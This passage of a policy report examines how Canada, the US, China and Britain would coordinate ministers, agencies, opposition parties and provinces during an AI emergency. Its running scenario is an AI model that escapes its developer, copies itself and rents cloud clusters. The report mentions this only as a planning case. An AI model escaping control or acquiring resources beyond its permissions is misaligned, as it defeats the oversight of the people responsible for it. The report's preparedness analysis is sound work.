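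| Canadian Security Intelligence Service | Public safety minister | Find out whether a foreign state was involved |
| National Defence | Defence minister | Protect military networks and lend specialists |
| Finance and Treasury Board | Their own ministers | Find and approve emergency money |
| Privy Council Office | Prime minister | Brief cabinet and press departments to agree |

Evan Solomon, the AI minister, works mainly through persuasion, spending and proposed legislation, none of which gives him command of anyone who could trace a copied model. When reporters asked him in September 2026 whether Canada was leading on AI safety, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, and to a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work, according to paNOW's *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). He had also discussed a "technology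 stability board" with his G7 counterparts. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that he wants the board to evaluate AI models before release.

He also had no permanent seat where ministers discuss security. In May, the Office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) listed him as a member of three cabinet committees, which deal with day-to-day operations, the economy and government efficiency. He was not on the committee for sovereignty and foreign relations or the National Security Council, in which the prime minister and eleven other ministers assess intelligence and Canada's strategic interests. The industry minister, Mélanie Joly, belonged to both, and a chair can invite guests. But ministers who attend only as guests may not have seen the earlier months of intelligence that would help them interpret the first report of an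 escape.

In a sudden crisis, the prime minister can call the Incident Response Group. The prime minister normally chairs it, and the emergency management minister is a core member. Its membership depends on the incident, so Solomon could join within hours of an escape. But because the group meets only in a crisis, its members may never have discussed AI together before.

Below the ministers, officials would follow Public Safety Canada's *Federal Emergency Response Plan* (2011), which is meant for every kind of hazard. Under the plan, a primary department has a mandate over a key part of the emergency, a supporting department helps it, and Public Safety Canada coordinates them all. The Government of Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) still present the plan as the framework for federal departments to work together. The *Federal Emergency Response Plan* lists cyber incidents among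 Canada's hazards and gives nanotechnology as its example of a risky scientific development, but it does not mention AI.

Suppose a cloud company calls at hour six. The Government Operations Centre, which Public Safety Canada staffs around the clock, sends other departments a first notification with an initial assessment of the risk. Its director general decides which outside experts to bring in, but a committee of assistant deputy ministers (senior officials two ranks below a minister) must approve the choice. The centre writes a decision brief with the facts and options. The assistant deputy ministers approve the content before it goes to the deputy ministers, the top civil servants in each department. The deputy ministers advise the ministers, who receive a summary in a cabinet committee.

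Each step gives someone a chance to catch a mistake but takes time. Officials can shorten the process by skipping enhanced reporting and risk assessment and going directly to the plan's highest level, full coordination of the federal response. They can also put representatives of the primary departments in the same room with authority to commit their departments. This approach is sound for a flood, but officials would want a much shorter route to a minister if an AI model could copy itself again while assistant deputy ministers were editing a briefing note.

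The plan also does not change who has authority. According to Public Safety Canada's *Transition Binder* (2025), the Government Operations Centre does not "direct or control" any federal or provincial body. In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, an official likewise said that departments carry out their own legal mandates while Public Safety acts as the hub. If the industry department wanted to keep a data centre running and the police wanted it off, the Operations Centre could arrange a meeting but could not choose between them. The dispute would go up to ministers. Public Safety Canada also warned that the scale of disasters was outpacing the system's ability to react. It was referring to wildfires and hurricanes, which Canada has decades of practice in handling.

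Cyber incidents have their own plans, and which one applies depends on who owns the computers. One plan covers the government's own systems. Public Safety Canada's *Federal Cyber Incident Response Plan* covers outside systems, which the Government of Canada describes as essential to Canadians' health, safety, security, defence or economic well-being. That plan might not apply to a rented cluster of chips until the model used the cluster to attack an essential system. If the model had opened an account and paid for the cluster, there might not even have been a break-in.

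Cyber leadership is also split. Public Safety Canada leads on policy, while the Communications Security Establishment has most of the technical skill. Their deputy heads co-chair a cyber security committee, which is the main coordinating body according to NSICOP's *Part IV*, a chapter of a 2022 review by parliamentarians with security clearances. Responsibility for responding to an escaped model could therefore fall to that committee or to the deputy ministers' committee for emergencies. Either would probably work, but the prime minister should choose one in advance.

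The Privy Council Office is the natural place to coordinate this work. In August 2026 it had a secretariat for the National Security Council and a deputy secretary for national security and intelligence (Privy Council Office, 2026). It has also hosted a workshop on AI and national security. The workshop's report, which the AI Governance Tracker dates to February 2026, examines five possible futures up to 2030.

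In March 2020 Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, added a cabinet committee on COVID-19 to the government's normal machinery, chaired by his deputy, Chrystia Freeland. A committee of deputy ministers monitored trends and decided which requests for federal staff and resources to meet first, according to a document released through the House of Commons of Canada (2021). The national security adviser and the Treasury Board had seats on that committee, and Public Safety provided its secretariat. The arrangement is a useful precedent for AI because the prime minister stayed involved without chairing every meeting, although the government set it up when the virus was already spreading.

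Money is less of an obstacle than authority. The Treasury Board manages a contingency fund, usually about $750 million, for urgent costs that cannot wait for Parliament, and this could pay many engineers. Departments could still lose a day arguing about whose budget should repay the fund, but the finance minister could prevent this by deciding that in advance.

### An advisory council instead of a task force

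On 2 October 2026, after AIGS had published its white paper, Mark Carney launched the National Council on Artificial Intelligence to give independent advice on the national AI strategy. The council is not the task force AIGS wanted. Its 13 members, named in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), include Bengio, the AI governance scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jody Thomas, a former national security adviser, but no ministers, opposition leaders or premiers.

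The council will advise mostly on economic goals, namely speeding up AI adoption, building Canadian companies and developing computing infrastructure, but also on making AI safer and protecting democracy. A small team in the Privy Council Office supports its members, but ministers and departments "remain accountable for policy decisions and implementation".

Tessari L’Allié wanted something stronger than the council. He lists task forces and committees among the tools governments need to "study the issues and direct action". The council can study the issues but not direct action. It could tell Carney that Canada is unprepared for an escaped model, but it could not make the defence and industry ministers agree on a plan, move staff between their departments or decide which other work should wait.

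It makes sense for outside experts to advise and the government to decide, because voters can remove a government that ignores a warning but not an expert who gives a bad one. Experts may also speak more freely if they do not have to defend the result. The council gives Carney better technical advice than most heads of government have available, and it has more security experience than its remit suggests. The Government of Canada listed 28 members of the advisory task force that preceded the national strategy, three of them under security, including Shelly Bruce, a former head of the Communications Security Establishment.

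The council could still help in an emergency if some members had security clearances and officials knew when to call them. Its announcement gives it no such role. Carney could easily add that role, but he would still need a body of ministers to act on what the experts told him.

### The American task force

The United States has gone further towards a central body. On 4 October 2026, Donald Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI, to coordinate federal work on AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that it is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency. The Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office are also members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff,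 Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

This committee has some features of a coordinator. Clayton can draw on the intelligence agencies' knowledge, and his access to the president should help him settle disputes. But he and Ferguson already have demanding jobs. The group's goals could also conflict, since Trump asked it both to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. The agencies that would judge whether a laboratory was safe are also its customers. In June, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump had directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping their systems controllable.

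The task force started quickly and had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It began with a 120-day clock, which would run out around mid-February 2027, and told the laboratories to report incidents, warning them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

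The main instrument of Trump's AI task force is the White House Accord, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. In early December, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and together they set deadlines for some of the accord's promises, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes deadlines for four main goals. By 31 December, each company must have both an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and reviews by company boards.

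Moving from promises to deadlines in two months is fast for any government. But the accord is not binding, and Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Ferguson's agency might provide a penalty indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. It could act against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but probably not against one that openly declined to hire one.

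A central body could face a harder dispute over cryptography. Suppose an AI company's model found a weakness in a widely used encryption method, and the National Security Agency (NSA) asked the company to pause that research and keep the finding secret.

The NSA has the expertise to make such a request, but its two jobs can conflict. It protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it may see value in a weakness that banks want to fix at once. The Commerce Department, which issues civilian encryption standards, and the Treasury, which is concerned with banks, could reasonably disagree with the NSA. The United States already has a process in which several agencies weigh whether to disclose a software flaw the government knows about or keep it for intelligence work. Discoveries by AI companies need a similar process, though it would be harder to run because the company already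 knows the secret and can refuse the request.

### China's emergency plans

China has added AI to a system it built for other disasters. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should have early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

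In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, issued a guide for companies that provide generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and it follows the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. A company handling a serious incident therefore follows much the same sequence as a city handling a flood, which should make it easier for officials from different ministries to understand one another.

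The guide mainly helps companies run their own response. It is less useful for deciding which ministry prevails, and China has several candidates, including its internet regulator and the Ministry of Emergency Management. Zhang and colleagues judge that current Chinese measures mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. They want developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The guide concerns services, so it may also fit unreleased models poorly. Still, Canada's all-hazards plan does not mention AI, and adding it to the existing plan, as China did, would require little of Ottawa.

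### What Britain learned from COVID-19

Britain's main crisis committee is COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where it meets. The prime minister or another senior minister chairs it, and the attendance changes with the crisis. COBR has no legal powers, so each minister must act through the powers of their own department. In an AI emergency it would need the AI Security Institute, which is part of the science and technology department, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

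Preparation before a crisis is less developed. For AI, it relies on the National Capabilities Assessment, the general test of readiness that Mengesha and colleagues found inadequate on its own. Such a test can show whether officials could find emergency power supplies for a hospital, but it is less likely to show whether anyone could decide at short notice which data centre to isolate.

The best evidence on how these arrangements perform under pressure comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which had powers to compel witnesses and documents. Its first report, in July 2024, found that Britain's planning system had become too complicated. The health department had been the lead department for pandemics, but a pandemic also disrupts schools, transport and employment. The inquiry recommended abolishing the lead-department model for preparing for emergencies that affect the whole of society. The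 Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, would take over that planning and check other departments' readiness. A single committee of ministers, under the prime minister or a deputy, would oversee the work.

Testimony from Helen MacNamara, then the second most senior official in the Cabinet Office, shows why that checking matters. She said that on 13 March 2020 a colleague working with the health department told her he had heard for years that there was a plan for a pandemic, and had just concluded that there was none. In a lead-department system, the centre is often told that plans exist but does not read them. An AI ministry could just as easily assure cabinet that it had a plan for loss of control.

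Britain's finance ministry, the Treasury, subsidized restaurant meals in August 2020 through its Eat Out to Help Out scheme, while the virus was still circulating. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that he had not seen the scheme before it was announced. The Treasury was doing its job by helping restaurants, but nobody had made sure that it first discussed the scheme with the people responsible for controlling the virus.

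These failures make a good case for moving decisions to the centre, but the inquiry's second report, in November 2025, found failings there too. COBR first met about the virus in January 2020, and Boris Johnson did not chair it until 2 March. The inquiry judged that the government had acted too late, and described a toxic and chaotic culture around the prime minister. It cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. That figure depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, but the finding about delay also rests on documents and testimony, and would stand without the modelling.

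Ministers also kept changing the committee structure. In March they moved from COBR to four committees on different aspects of the crisis, and around the end of May they replaced those with one committee for strategy and another for operations. In its January 2025 response to the inquiry's first report, the government kept lead departments but promised a stronger role for the Cabinet Office in the largest crises.

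Britain's experience of the pandemic counts against relying on a lead department in an AI emergency that reaches hospitals, banks and power grids at once. It also supports putting the prime minister in charge of everything, but less strongly, because the centre of government can fail too. The comparison is limited because a pandemic lasts for months, while the decisive part of a model's escape might last a day. A slow committee would therefore do more damage in an AI emergency, and an exhausted one perhaps less.

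### Speed against overload and groupthink

A head of government can settle in ten minutes what deputy ministers might discuss for two days. The scenario that matters most for a wide shutdown is an escaped model. The minister who wants to stop it and the minister who wants to keep hospitals online would both have a strong case, and no coordinator or lead minister could comfortably overrule either of them.

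The task force that AIGS proposes would be another permanent demand on the prime minister's time. Carney already chairs two of the eight regular cabinet committees, as well as the Incident Response Group when it meets, according to The Hill Times' *Return of P&P Cabinet Committee signals Carney’s ‘government by cabinet’*. More committees can also cause confusion. When Carney reorganized cabinet in 2025, Policy Magazine's *Process, Process, Process* welcomed the removal of two committees with ambiguous mandates, known only as "A" and "B". If every question about AI goes to the prime minister, minor questions will delay major ones, and the response will stop whenever he is unavailable.

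Delegation solves much of this. A lead minister could ask cloud companies to suspend suspicious accounts immediately, since the companies can restore an account if the suspicion proves wrong. Only the wide shutdown would need to wait for the prime minister, or for a named deputy if the prime minister could not be reached within, say, thirty minutes. Cabinet could agree on that division in an afternoon beforehand, but would find it much harder during an escape, when each minister could see which decision would hurt their own department.

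Groupthink is harder to fix. It occurs when members of a close group stop questioning what they all believe, and the UK inquiry found it among the experts and officials who had prepared for influenza. Groups advising on AI seem especially prone to it. Few people understand frontier models, many of those who do have worked for the same handful of companies, and secrecy prevents governments from consulting other experts. If the developer's engineers were sure that the model had escaped through a testing mistake, ministers might hear from nobody who could argue that a foreign state had stolen it.

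The inquiry recommended regularly using red teams, people outside the planning group who challenge its assumptions. Canada could recruit a red team from the AI Safety Institute, the universities and the new national council. A full review would take too long during a fast crisis, but one expert with security clearance could still ask which facts would show that the first explanation was wrong. The convoy case, in which cabinet did not wait for a second threat assessment, shows the danger of skipping that step.

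For Canada, a mixed design looks better than any of the four alone. Public Safety Canada already coordinates emergency responses, so it could be the lead department for an escaped model. The Communications Security Establishment would be in charge of tracing the model, and the AI Safety Institute would assess it. A small standing committee of ministers would meet every month or two under the prime minister or a deputy. It would include Solomon, so that he and the security ministers had read the same intelligence before they needed it. The Privy Council Office would test the departments' plans.

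This choice is open to reasonable objections, since Public Safety Canada has admitted that its system is under strain and it has fewer technical experts than the Communications Security Establishment. But an intelligence agency would be an awkward public leader for a response that has to reassure hospitals and cloud customers, and technical experts can advise a lead department without running it. A two-hour exercise, beginning with an unannounced call from a cloud company at three in the morning, would test whether the arrangement worked.

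## How could opposition parties be brought in?

A prime minister can tell ministers to settle a disagreement but has no such authority over an opposition leader who hopes to win the next election. Opposition parties matter to AI policy because they may inherit it. The AIGS white paper's chart of AI impacts runs to about 2040, though Tessari L'Allié puts question marks beside the later dates. Canada has three federal elections scheduled before 2040, two of them before the government's 2034 target for business adoption of AI.

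Companies and allies consider whether a policy will survive a change of government, as they have in Canadian climate policy. A Liberal government ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, and a Conservative government announced in 2011 that Canada would leave it, without needing a vote in Parliament. Investors later doubted that Canada's carbon price would last, so in 2023 a federal fund contracted to buy one Alberta company's carbon credits at a set price for 15 years. Similarly, a cloud company required to improve how it isolates suspicious servers would spend less on this if it expected the next government to drop the requirement. A foreign government would also want to know whether the next prime minister would continue any AI talks Canada had organized. Canada joined an AI safety declaration in November 2026, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can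 it do?* (2026) questioned its force, and a new government could probably ignore it more easily than Kyoto.

Cross-party agreement helps most with measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, such as backup systems for hospitals or years of treaty negotiations. It doesn't guarantee that a policy will last, because parties change leaders and positions. Some policies survive without it because voters come to like them.

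### From a phone call to a shared cabinet

Governments can involve their opponents in at least five ways, each of which asks more of the opposition than the one before.

| Arrangement | What the opposition gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential briefings | Early knowledge of the facts | Freedom to use those facts in public |
| Cleared committee of parliamentarians | Regular access to secret files | Control over what it can publish |
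| Special oversight committee | A public platform for questioning ministers | Time, and the comfort of criticizing from a distance |
| Seats on a task force | A voice before the government decides | Some freedom to disown the decision |
| Coalition government | Ministries and a share of executive power | Its role as the alternative government |

Briefings are the easiest option to arrange. In the escaped-model scenario, the prime minister could call the other party leaders on the first day and explain why officials wanted to suspend certain accounts. The leaders would then be less likely to contradict the government's instructions out of ignorance. But leaders must first agree to receive secret information, which has become a political dispute in Canada.

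The dispute grew after June 2024, when the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) reported that some politicians had knowingly helped foreign states interfere in Canadian politics. The NDP leader, Jagmeet Singh, and the Green leader, Elizabeth May, obtained security clearance and read the full report, which left Singh more alarmed but reassured May. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, refused to seek clearance, saying the secrecy rules would stop him from speaking freely and holding the government to account. That October, Justin Trudeau told a public inquiry that he had the names of Conservatives who were involved in foreign interference or at risk of it. He urged Poilievre to get cleared, and Poilievre told him to publish the names.

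Poilievre's refusal made it harder for him to deal with any problem in his own party. But Trudeau's testimony gave opposition leaders a reason to be wary, because a prime minister who controls secret information can use it against a rival who cannot check it. Security screening was still a partisan subject in August 2026, when a Canadian intern at NATO faced espionage charges. Poilievre said Mark Carney had "a lot of explaining to do" about the government's screening, and Carney said the active investigation limited what he could discuss (Winnipeg Free Press, *Poilievre says Carney must explain 'failed' screening*, 2026).

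In an AI emergency, the government need not wait for the parties to settle this. On the first day, opposition leaders mostly need to know which services are at risk and what the government will ask people to do, and officials could tell them that without revealing intelligence sources. The parties could agree beforehand that leaders may criticize any decision but will not disclose operational details, such as which servers officials are about to search.

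### Parliamentarians with security clearances

Canada gives members of several parties access to classified information through a permanent committee, the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP). Parliament created it in 2017, and it includes both MPs and senators. Members need a top secret clearance and swear an oath of secrecy, and they cannot claim parliamentary privilege as a defence if they leak. The committee reports to the prime minister, who can order redactions on security grounds before Parliament sees the report. Ministers can also withhold some information from the committee.

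The arrangement broke down in 2021. The House of Commons had ordered the government to hand over documents about two scientists dismissed from the national microbiology laboratory in Winnipeg. The government sent them to NSICOP instead. The Conservatives withdrew their members, arguing that the government was using a secret committee to keep them from the elected House. The parties eventually agreed that a small group of MPs would read the files and former judges would decide what could be published. The government released most of the material in February 2024, and the MPs concluded that the government had earlier withheld much of it to avoid embarrassment rather than to protect national security.

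A cleared committee can therefore build knowledge across parties, but a government can also use it to keep awkward documents out of view. Before an AI crisis, NSICOP could study whether the Communications Security Establishment and the Canadian AI Safety Institute could trace and assess an escaped model. Members of every major party would then understand the gaps. Its reviews usually take many months, so it could not supervise a response that lasted a few days.

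### Oversight during the emergency

New Zealand set up a faster and more public body in March 2020. Its Parliament was about to stop meeting normally because of the COVID-19 lockdown, so members created an Epidemic Response Committee and made Simon Bridges, the leader of the opposition, its chair. Six of its 11 members came from opposition parties. The committee met by video several mornings a week, questioned ministers, officials and outside experts, and broadcast its hearings live.

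The committee could summon people and papers, but it could not veto the lockdown or other government decisions. Jacinda Ardern's government could therefore act quickly while its opponents asked about testing, contact tracing and help for businesses. The committee also demanded the legal advice behind the lockdown, which the government refused to release. The committee was right to ask, because in August 2020 the High Court ruled that the first nine days of the order to stay at home had been justified but unlawful.

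The committee gave Bridges a national platform, but many voters disliked his criticism of the lockdown in April, and his party replaced him as leader in May, days before Parliament closed the committee. An opposition leader considering a similar job in an AI emergency might remember that frightened people can resent criticism of their government. The committee also worked in unusual conditions, since the country was small, its parliament had a single chamber, and much of the evidence about the virus was public.

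Canada's oversight of the 2022 convoy emergency started later. Parliament set up the joint committee required by the Emergencies Act only in March, after the emergency had ended. Its three co-chairs were a senator, a New Democrat and a member of the Bloc Québécois, the Quebec party that favours independence. The Conservatives, the largest opposition party and among the strongest critics of the declaration, had no co-chair. Ministers refused to disclose the legal advice they had relied on, and members argued at length over the translation of evidence. The committee was still at work more than a year after the separate public inquiry had reported.

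An escaped-model emergency could also be over before such a committee first met. Parliament could avoid this by choosing the members, chair and secrecy rules in advance, so that the committee could hold its first hearing within two days of a declaration. The early hearings would probably do little to improve containment, but ministers might keep better records if they expected to be questioned within days.

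### A seat where the decisions are made

The AIGS task force would bring opposition leaders closer to the decisions. The white paper's recommendation to "involve" them could mean either membership or occasional consultation. Elsewhere, the paper recommends only that parties be well informed and able to coordinate. An opposition leader would want to know which role was being offered before accepting.

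Canada has one encouraging precedent for working across parties on a long and dangerous commitment. In October 2007 Stephen Harper, a Conservative prime minister without a majority, asked John Manley, a former Liberal deputy prime minister, to lead a panel on Canada's military mission in Afghanistan. In January 2008 the panel recommended staying in Kandahar only if allies sent another 1,000 soldiers and Canada obtained helicopters and drones. Harper then negotiated the terms with the Liberal leader, Stéphane Dion. In March the House of Commons voted 198 to 77 to extend the mission until 2011, with the NDP and the Bloc opposed. The end date stayed in place through two elections, and combat operations stopped in July 2011.

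The Afghan agreement covered one mission, with conditions and an end date that both large parties could explain to their voters. A permanent task force on all of AGI would offer the parties less certainty. Manley was also out of politics, so he could advise Harper without worrying about how his own party would attack the result. A sitting opposition leader would have to hear a plan in private and decide days later whether to oppose it in the House.

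If opposition leaders join a task force, the government should limit their role. They could help choose the scenarios, triggers and exercises, and publish a dissent when they disagree. Ministers would still issue the orders and be accountable for them. In the escaped-model scenario, the opposition could help decide beforehand which hospitals must stay online, but an emergency shutdown should not require its approval.

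### Two wartime coalitions

In a coalition, opposition parties join the government. Britain formed one in May 1940, after a disastrous campaign in Norway. Labour refused to serve under the Conservative prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, but agreed to join Winston Churchill. Labour's leader and deputy leader, Clement Attlee and Arthur Greenwood, took two of the five places in the war cabinet, and Ernest Bevin, a trade union leader, became minister of labour with power to direct workers into essential jobs. Unions were more willing to accept these controls from Bevin than they would have been from a Conservative.

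Labour gave up normal opposition for five years, and Parliament repeatedly postponed the general election. Labour still won a large majority in July 1945, after voters had seen its ministers run much of the country. But wartime Britain had three conditions that are currently absent for AI: an unmistakable enemy, broad public agreement on the aim, and parties that expected to separate when the war ended.

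Canada's Union government of 1917 shows the risk of forming a coalition when the country is divided over its central measure. Robert Borden, the Conservative prime minister, wanted conscription for the First World War. The Liberal leader, Wilfrid Laurier, refused to join him, partly because French-speaking Quebec strongly opposed conscription. Borden recruited Liberals from English-speaking Canada instead. His government also changed the election law, giving the vote to female relatives of soldiers and taking it from many immigrants born in enemy countries.

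The Unionist coalition won 153 of the 235 seats in December 1917. Although it included members of both major parties, it won only three of the 65 seats in Quebec, the province that most opposed its main policy, conscription. The following spring, soldiers in Quebec City fired on a crowd during riots against conscription and killed at least four people. The coalition got its conscription law and increased the number of soldiers, but it divided the Liberals and left the Conservatives weak in Quebec for decades.

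A Canadian coalition on AI could make the same mistake if it recruited politicians who already agreed with the prime minister and called the result national unity. A government that wanted to restrict large data centres, for example, would have to win over people who expected jobs from them. A coalition would also take too long to negotiate during a model's escape, which would last only a few days. It makes more sense as a response to years of severe unemployment or international conflict, and even then only if the parties agree on the main measures.

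### What Canadian parties want now

Canada's parties criticized the June 2026 AI strategy for different reasons. The deputy Conservative leader, Melissa Lantsman, told Global News that the plan was ambitious but lacked detail, and that the safety and security it promised were "nowhere to be found in the documents". She also doubted that it would create 90,000 jobs for young people, because Canada had lost more than 112,000 jobs since January. The NDP leader, Avi Lewis, wanted a strong regulatory framework in place before the government encouraged companies to adopt AI. He was most concerned about workers, privacy, young people, and supplies of water and energy.

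Independent experts also found Canada's 50-page AI strategy "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026). Officials at the launch repeatedly declined to say how many jobs AI might eliminate. The Government of Canada had received more than 11,000 submissions before writing the strategy, but wide consultation does not commit the opposition to keeping it.

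Some politicians have gone much further than their parties. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, asked Canadian lawmakers to support an international ban. Its *Campaign Statement* says that protecting Canadians from superintelligence "must be a national security priority". It asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime, in which countries would promise not to build superintelligence and could check one another's compliance. More than 30 MPs and senators supported the campaign days before the strategy came out, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*.

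The Bloc's caucus probably accounts for most of that total. The party won 22 seats in 2025, and Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all its MPs. His was one of only 13 entries on the campaign's page in early June. The other 12 came from three Liberal MPs, four Conservative MPs, one independent MP and four senators. The three Liberals, Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, are all former ministers. No New Democrat or Green appeared on the page.

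The campaign is still broader than most on such a drastic policy. The Bloc's collective signature is especially significant because a cross-party body without the Bloc would leave out the party that has most clearly endorsed a ban, as well as many Quebec voters. But neither the Liberals nor the Conservatives signed as a party, and a backbencher can sign a statement without having to pay for inspectors or explain what Canada would do if the United States refused to join.

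ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, so roughly a quarter of those it briefed had signed, or fewer if many Bloc MPs signed without attending a briefing. Connor Leahy, an ally of the group, also made its case in committee. In testimony published by the House of Commons of Canada, he urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence on Canadian soil and to seek an agreement to monitor precursors such as AI systems that improve themselves.

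Parties might agree most easily at present on narrower safety rules. In September 2026, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that fall. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, noted that it was unclear whether he meant the digital safety bill already before Parliament or a separate law. Chatbot rules would do little about an escaped model, but a modest duty to report dangerous incidents would help with both chatbot harms and escaped models. Conservatives who complain about missing safety measures and New Democrats who want regulation would have difficulty opposing such a duty.

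### Congress after the midterms

In the United States, the opposition Democrats will control congressional committees and gain the power to subpoena witnesses when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Their nominee for speaker of the House, Hakeem Jeffries, said in September that lawmakers must "act urgently" on AI (ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026)). He is creating a House select committee on AI.

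A party may find it easier to win an election on AI than to agree on a law. According to *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), Democrats relied partly on scepticism about AI in their midterm campaign. In September an AI tool built by one of Jeffries's staff recommended "hearings/oversight" rather than a bill. Jeffries's office said he did not know about the tool and never used its material. The advice was still politically shrewd, because a hearing lets a party attack a company without settling its own disagreements about regulation.

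The recent fight over Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was largely about who would question the company. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November with Trump's support, while Congress was investigating how its advanced chips had reached China despite export controls. Both parties were concerned. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) records Democratic promises of a wide investigation and a joint statement from three Republican committee chairs that Huang's return did not resolve the national security questions.

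Those chairs had planned to interview Huang together in private on 1 December. The day before, Democrats complained that Republicans had excluded the House Intelligence Committee. Jim Himes, its senior Democrat, blamed the committee's Republican chair, Rick Crawford, and said its regular intelligence briefings made its members uniquely qualified to question Huang about the chips. Solender and Curi (2026) pointed out in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* that disputes over committee territory often slow Congress down. Jeffries's new committee could cause more of these disputes, since the existing committees may not want to give up their work on AI.

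Two other House committees questioned Huang for about 12 hours. He said Nvidia had followed export rules and not knowingly diverted chips to China. The Republican chairs were dissatisfied too, and one accused him of "willful blindness" to security risks, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). Huang then met Himes separately, which angered the Republican chairman (CBS News' *Nvidia's Huang meets with top Democrat on House Intelligence Committee* (2026)). CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang to appear for classified hearing with House Intelligence Committee* (2026) reported that by 4 December he was due to appear at a classified hearing of the House Intelligence Committee, which had missed the interview.

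The parties largely agreed about the problem but still spent days fighting over access. In an AI emergency, several committees might each demand time with the same engineers at the same time. Congress could reduce that risk by deciding in advance which committee would hear secret evidence and by letting members of both parties attend. Its Cold War joint committee, which had unusual authority over atomic energy, is a precedent for combining the work of both chambers.

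### Can the opposition help and still criticize?

The main objection to cross-party government is that it weakens scrutiny. A party that helped choose a policy has a reason to defend it, and members who know secrets may stay silent even about things they could lawfully discuss. Groupthink among a government's AI advisers could also spread to the other parties. If every party leader heard the same mistaken briefing, voters might hear the same confident message from all of them, with no party questioning it.

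Coalitions reduce criticism without ending it. In July 1942, after military defeats in North Africa, British MPs forced a debate on a motion of no confidence in the direction of the war. Churchill's government won by 475 votes to 25. The debate was public and often fierce, but the critics had no realistic chance of removing ministers whose parties controlled almost the whole House. Most of the effective opposition had to come from people disobeying their own leaders, as when Labour MPs rebelled in 1943 over the government's cautious response to proposals for a welfare state.

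An opposition that stays outside a government task force can support urgent action and still get its worst parts removed. In March 2020 the Canadian government wanted to pass emergency COVID-19 aid within days. Its draft bill would also have let the finance minister tax and spend without Parliament's approval until the end of 2021. The opposition parties objected, ministers removed the broadest powers, and Parliament passed the aid that week. If opposition leaders had helped write the bill inside a task force, they might have caught the problem earlier, but they might have found it harder to condemn the bill in public.

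New Zealand's committee supports the same conclusion, because Bridges could accept the need for a strong response to the virus and still ask whether the lockdown was lawful. An opposition chair could still use hearings to delay a response, or leak a secret for political advantage. Those risks are manageable if the committee has no veto over urgent orders and its members accept the same penalties for leaking as officials do.

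For Canada, this suggests briefing all party leaders early and giving an opposition MP the chair of a special AI oversight committee. The chair need not be a party leader, so a dispute over one leader's security clearance would not stop the committee's work. During an escape, members could question the developer, the cloud companies and ministers in private, then publish the evidence once it was safe. The House committees released a redacted 253-page transcript of Huang's interview within three days (NPR, *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times*, 2026). An AI committee might need longer to protect details that could help another model escape, but it should have a publication deadline that ministers cannot extend by themselves.

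## How could federal and provincial governments act together?

A premier, unlike an opposition leader, can carry out part of the federal government's response to an AI emergency or refuse to. In the escaped-model scenario, provinces regulate the land under the buildings where the Canadian copies run and the grids that power them. The copies may also be running alongside the records of provincial hospitals.

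### Who holds which lever

The Constitution Act, 1867 lists which subjects belong to Parliament and which belong to the provincial legislatures. AI is on neither list, so a court would ask what a particular AI law mainly does. Provinces largely control electricity, land, property and contract law, health care, education and much of policing. Ottawa controls telecommunications, criminal law, defence and foreign affairs.

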